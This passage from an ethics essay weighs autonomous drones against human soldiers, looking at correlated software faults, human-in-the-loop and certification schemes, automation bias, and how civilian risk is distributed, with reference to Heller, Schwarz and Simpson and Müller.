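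His point holds for each name on the list, but the length of the list matters too. Suppose analysts working alone list 100 people and get 20% of them wrong, while analysts using a program list 10,000 and get only 10% wrong. The program halves the error rate, but the number of people wrongly listed rises from 20 to 1,000. An army might answer that the program also finds 9,000 fighters instead of 80, but that doesn't reduce the danger to the people wrongly listed.

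### One fault in a thousand machines

Two forces with the same average error rate can pose very different dangers. Suppose an army posts a soldier in each of a thousand villages, and each soldier has a 1% chance of fatally shooting a farmer on any evening, independently of the others. On average, ten farmers die each evening, and the number is nearly always between 2 and 20.

Now suppose the army instead sends a thousand drones with identical software. The software has one fault, which is that it mistakes wet tools for gun barrels when a low sun makes them shine. On 99 evenings out of 100, the light is different and nobody dies. On the other evening, every drone kills a farmer. The average is still ten deaths an evening, but the deaths now come in rare massacres of a thousand people instead of a steady series of killings.

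The drones' fault is also harder to discover in advance. In fifty evenings of trials, the soldiers would probably shoot about 500 farmers, so the problem would be obvious. The drones would have about a 60% chance of getting through all fifty without a mistake. An enemy who discovered the fault first might be able to trigger it.

Machines have an advantage after a mistake, because engineers can correct every copy at once, while an army has to retrain soldiers one by one. The army can also limit the damage by launching the drones in small groups and checking the results of each group before sending the next. If it had done this on the bad evening and stopped after the first ten attacks, ten farmers would have died. Checking each group works only if someone finds out quickly whom the drones have killed. The army could also use several programs from different makers, which would be less likely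 to fail at the same time than copies of one program.

Soldiers' mistakes aren't fully independent either. A false radio warning about men in white robes can mislead soldiers across a battalion. But some soldiers will miss the message, and others will know a man who fits the description.

### Approving, cancelling and blocking

Campaigners often want a person to keep "meaningful human control" over every attack. Heller quotes three conditions for this from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts. The person must understand the situation around the target, have time to think about it, and be able to stop the attack quickly.

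A person can share control with a machine in several ways. Müller explains to To Vima that someone who approves each target is "in the loop", and someone who can only cancel an attack is "on the loop". The roles can also be reversed, so that a soldier chooses the target and a machine can block the shot but never start an attack. Arkin's governor could work this way if engineers connected it to a soldier's weapon.

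The next table applies these arrangements to the thousand encounters in the village, with 900 farmers and 100 fighters. It assumes that the person and the machine make mistakes independently, each at the same rate as before.

| Who decides | Fighters shot | Farmers killed |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier alone | 80 | 45 |
| Drone alone | 80 | 9 |
| Drone proposes, and a person examines every case afresh | 64 | Fewer than 1 |
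| Drone proposes, and a person accepts nine in ten without looking | 78 | 8 |
| Soldier chooses, and a machine can only block | 64 | Fewer than 1 |

Under the best arrangements, a farmer dies only if the person and the machine both mistake him for a fighter. But they would often make the same mistake, because at dusk a hoe can look like a rifle to both. If the machine blocked only half of the soldiers' mistaken shots, 22 or 23 farmers would die, more than if the army had sent the drone alone. Sixteen more fighters would also survive than if the soldiers or the drone had acted alone, and some of them might attack the post.

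Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer, explains the difference between examining every case and accepting most of them. According to research Heller cites, it affects experts as much as anyone else and teams as much as individuals, and warnings don't prevent it. It gets worse when people are doing several tasks at once, and when the machine is usually right. An officer who has checked 500 targets and found no mistake will probably look less carefully at the next one.

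An officer can have good reason to trust a machine's judgement of a target over his own. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the officer 95%, and their mistakes are independent, the machine is right in about five of every six cases where they disagree. An officer who always followed his own opinion would therefore make more mistakes overall. But wrongly accepting a target kills a civilian, which is worse than letting a fighter live by wrongly rejecting one. It therefore makes sense to let the officer stop an attack whenever he has doubts, even though he will usually be wrong when he disagrees with the machine.

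People can also trust a machine too little. Heller mentions the American destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017. Its captain had refused to trust a new navigation system because it had been unreliable. Heller also argues that a person who can only cancel attacks is in an especially difficult position, because constant watching is exhausting, but someone who hasn't been concentrating is likely to make mistakes when he suddenly has to.

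A machine that can only block shots avoids some of this. If the soldier trusts it too much when it blocks a shot, a fighter will probably escape. But the soldier may shoot more carelessly because he expects the machine to block his mistaken shots, and he may die if it blocks one he needed to take.

Heller concludes that we want people in the loop only when we can't trust the weapons. But checking a machine's choices is one of the main ways to learn whether we can trust it. An army that removes the people doing this because the machine did well in one war may not notice if it does badly in the next.

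### Deciding beforehand

Heller would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", in which people exercise their judgement before the fighting instead of during it. He says that those who program and activate a weapon have the same biases as everyone else, but they decide in calmer moments, when fear and exhaustion distort their thinking less. Under his relational test, a state would have to show that the weapon does at least as well as soldiers in each kind of combat where the state plans to use it. If Wood is right, the certificate should also specify who may operate the weapon.

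Certification seems well suited to ship defence, where next year's missiles will probably resemble this year's. It is less suited to the village, where the officer also decided calmly but couldn't know who would be at the ditch an hour later. The people who certify the weapon may also work for the army that wants to use it.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) thinks discussions of "responsible AI" have focused too much on legal compliance, since not everything lawful is ethical. She traces "responsibility" to Latin roots meaning to pledge in return, and takes it to describe a relation in which one person answers to another. She wants us to ask whether what armies are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future.

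Unlike a certificate, an officer could answer to the farmer's brother, if his army required him to visit the family, explain his choice of threshold and accept the consequences. Schwarz's account therefore gives a reason to name the people who must answer for a weapon, as Chateigner also proposes, but it doesn't clearly rule the weapon out. Her question about the future is partly about consequences, which is the kind of question Heller wants to ask. He thinks the most persuasive objection to such weapons is the danger that they will make it easier for democracies to go to war, but he adds that most modern weapons have had the same effect.

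### Whose risk goes down?

Even if the army can show that its drones kill fewer civilians overall, it must still justify the risk to each person who remains in danger. Simpson and Müller (2015) set two conditions for this in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*. The weapons must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows.

Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to explain why looking at the total number of deaths isn't enough. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some hazard, so we can expect 40 deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another nearly removes the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, which leaves 11. The second policy saves more lives, but it makes a million people five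 times as likely to die from the hazard so that the others can be safer. Simpson and Müller agree with Lenman that precautions should aim at the safety of each person affected.

They think that good enough robots would be more like a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam creates a new danger because it might burst, but the villagers are all safer if that is less likely to drown them than the floods were. The robots would also leave nobody worse off, although the benefits would be unequal, because they would remove the risk to one side's soldiers but only reduce the risk to the other side's civilians.

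The drones in the village might fail this test. They save 36 lives overall, but if most of their victims come from the minority who dress like the fighters, those farmers may be in more danger from the drones than from unprejudiced soldiers. The drones would then resemble Lenman's second policy. To meet the first condition, the army would have to correct the software or keep the drones away from where the minority lives.

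Simpson and Müller also explain how people can die without anyone being to blame. An engineer who builds a bridge to a proper standard isn't at fault if a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys it. Similarly, if the authorities set a high enough standard for a weapon, its makers meet that standard and commanders use the weapon within its limits, nobody need be to blame for the few civilians it still kills. Someone may still owe their families compensation, as a drug company may when a useful medicine harms a patient.

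The first condition also depends on what would have happened without the drones. If the army would never have risked its soldiers in the village, the farmers faced no risk from it, and any drone makes them less safe. Simpson and Müller consider it a serious objection that such weapons might make war too likely, and they say that their two conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

Their second condition is stricter than Heller's test, which requires only that the machine do at least as well as soldiers. The drone that kills 9 farmers instead of 45 passes that test easily. But suppose a rested officer who examined each case afresh could reduce the 9 to 2, and the army had enough time and officers for this. If the army left him out to save money, it would be imposing an avoidable risk on the farmers.
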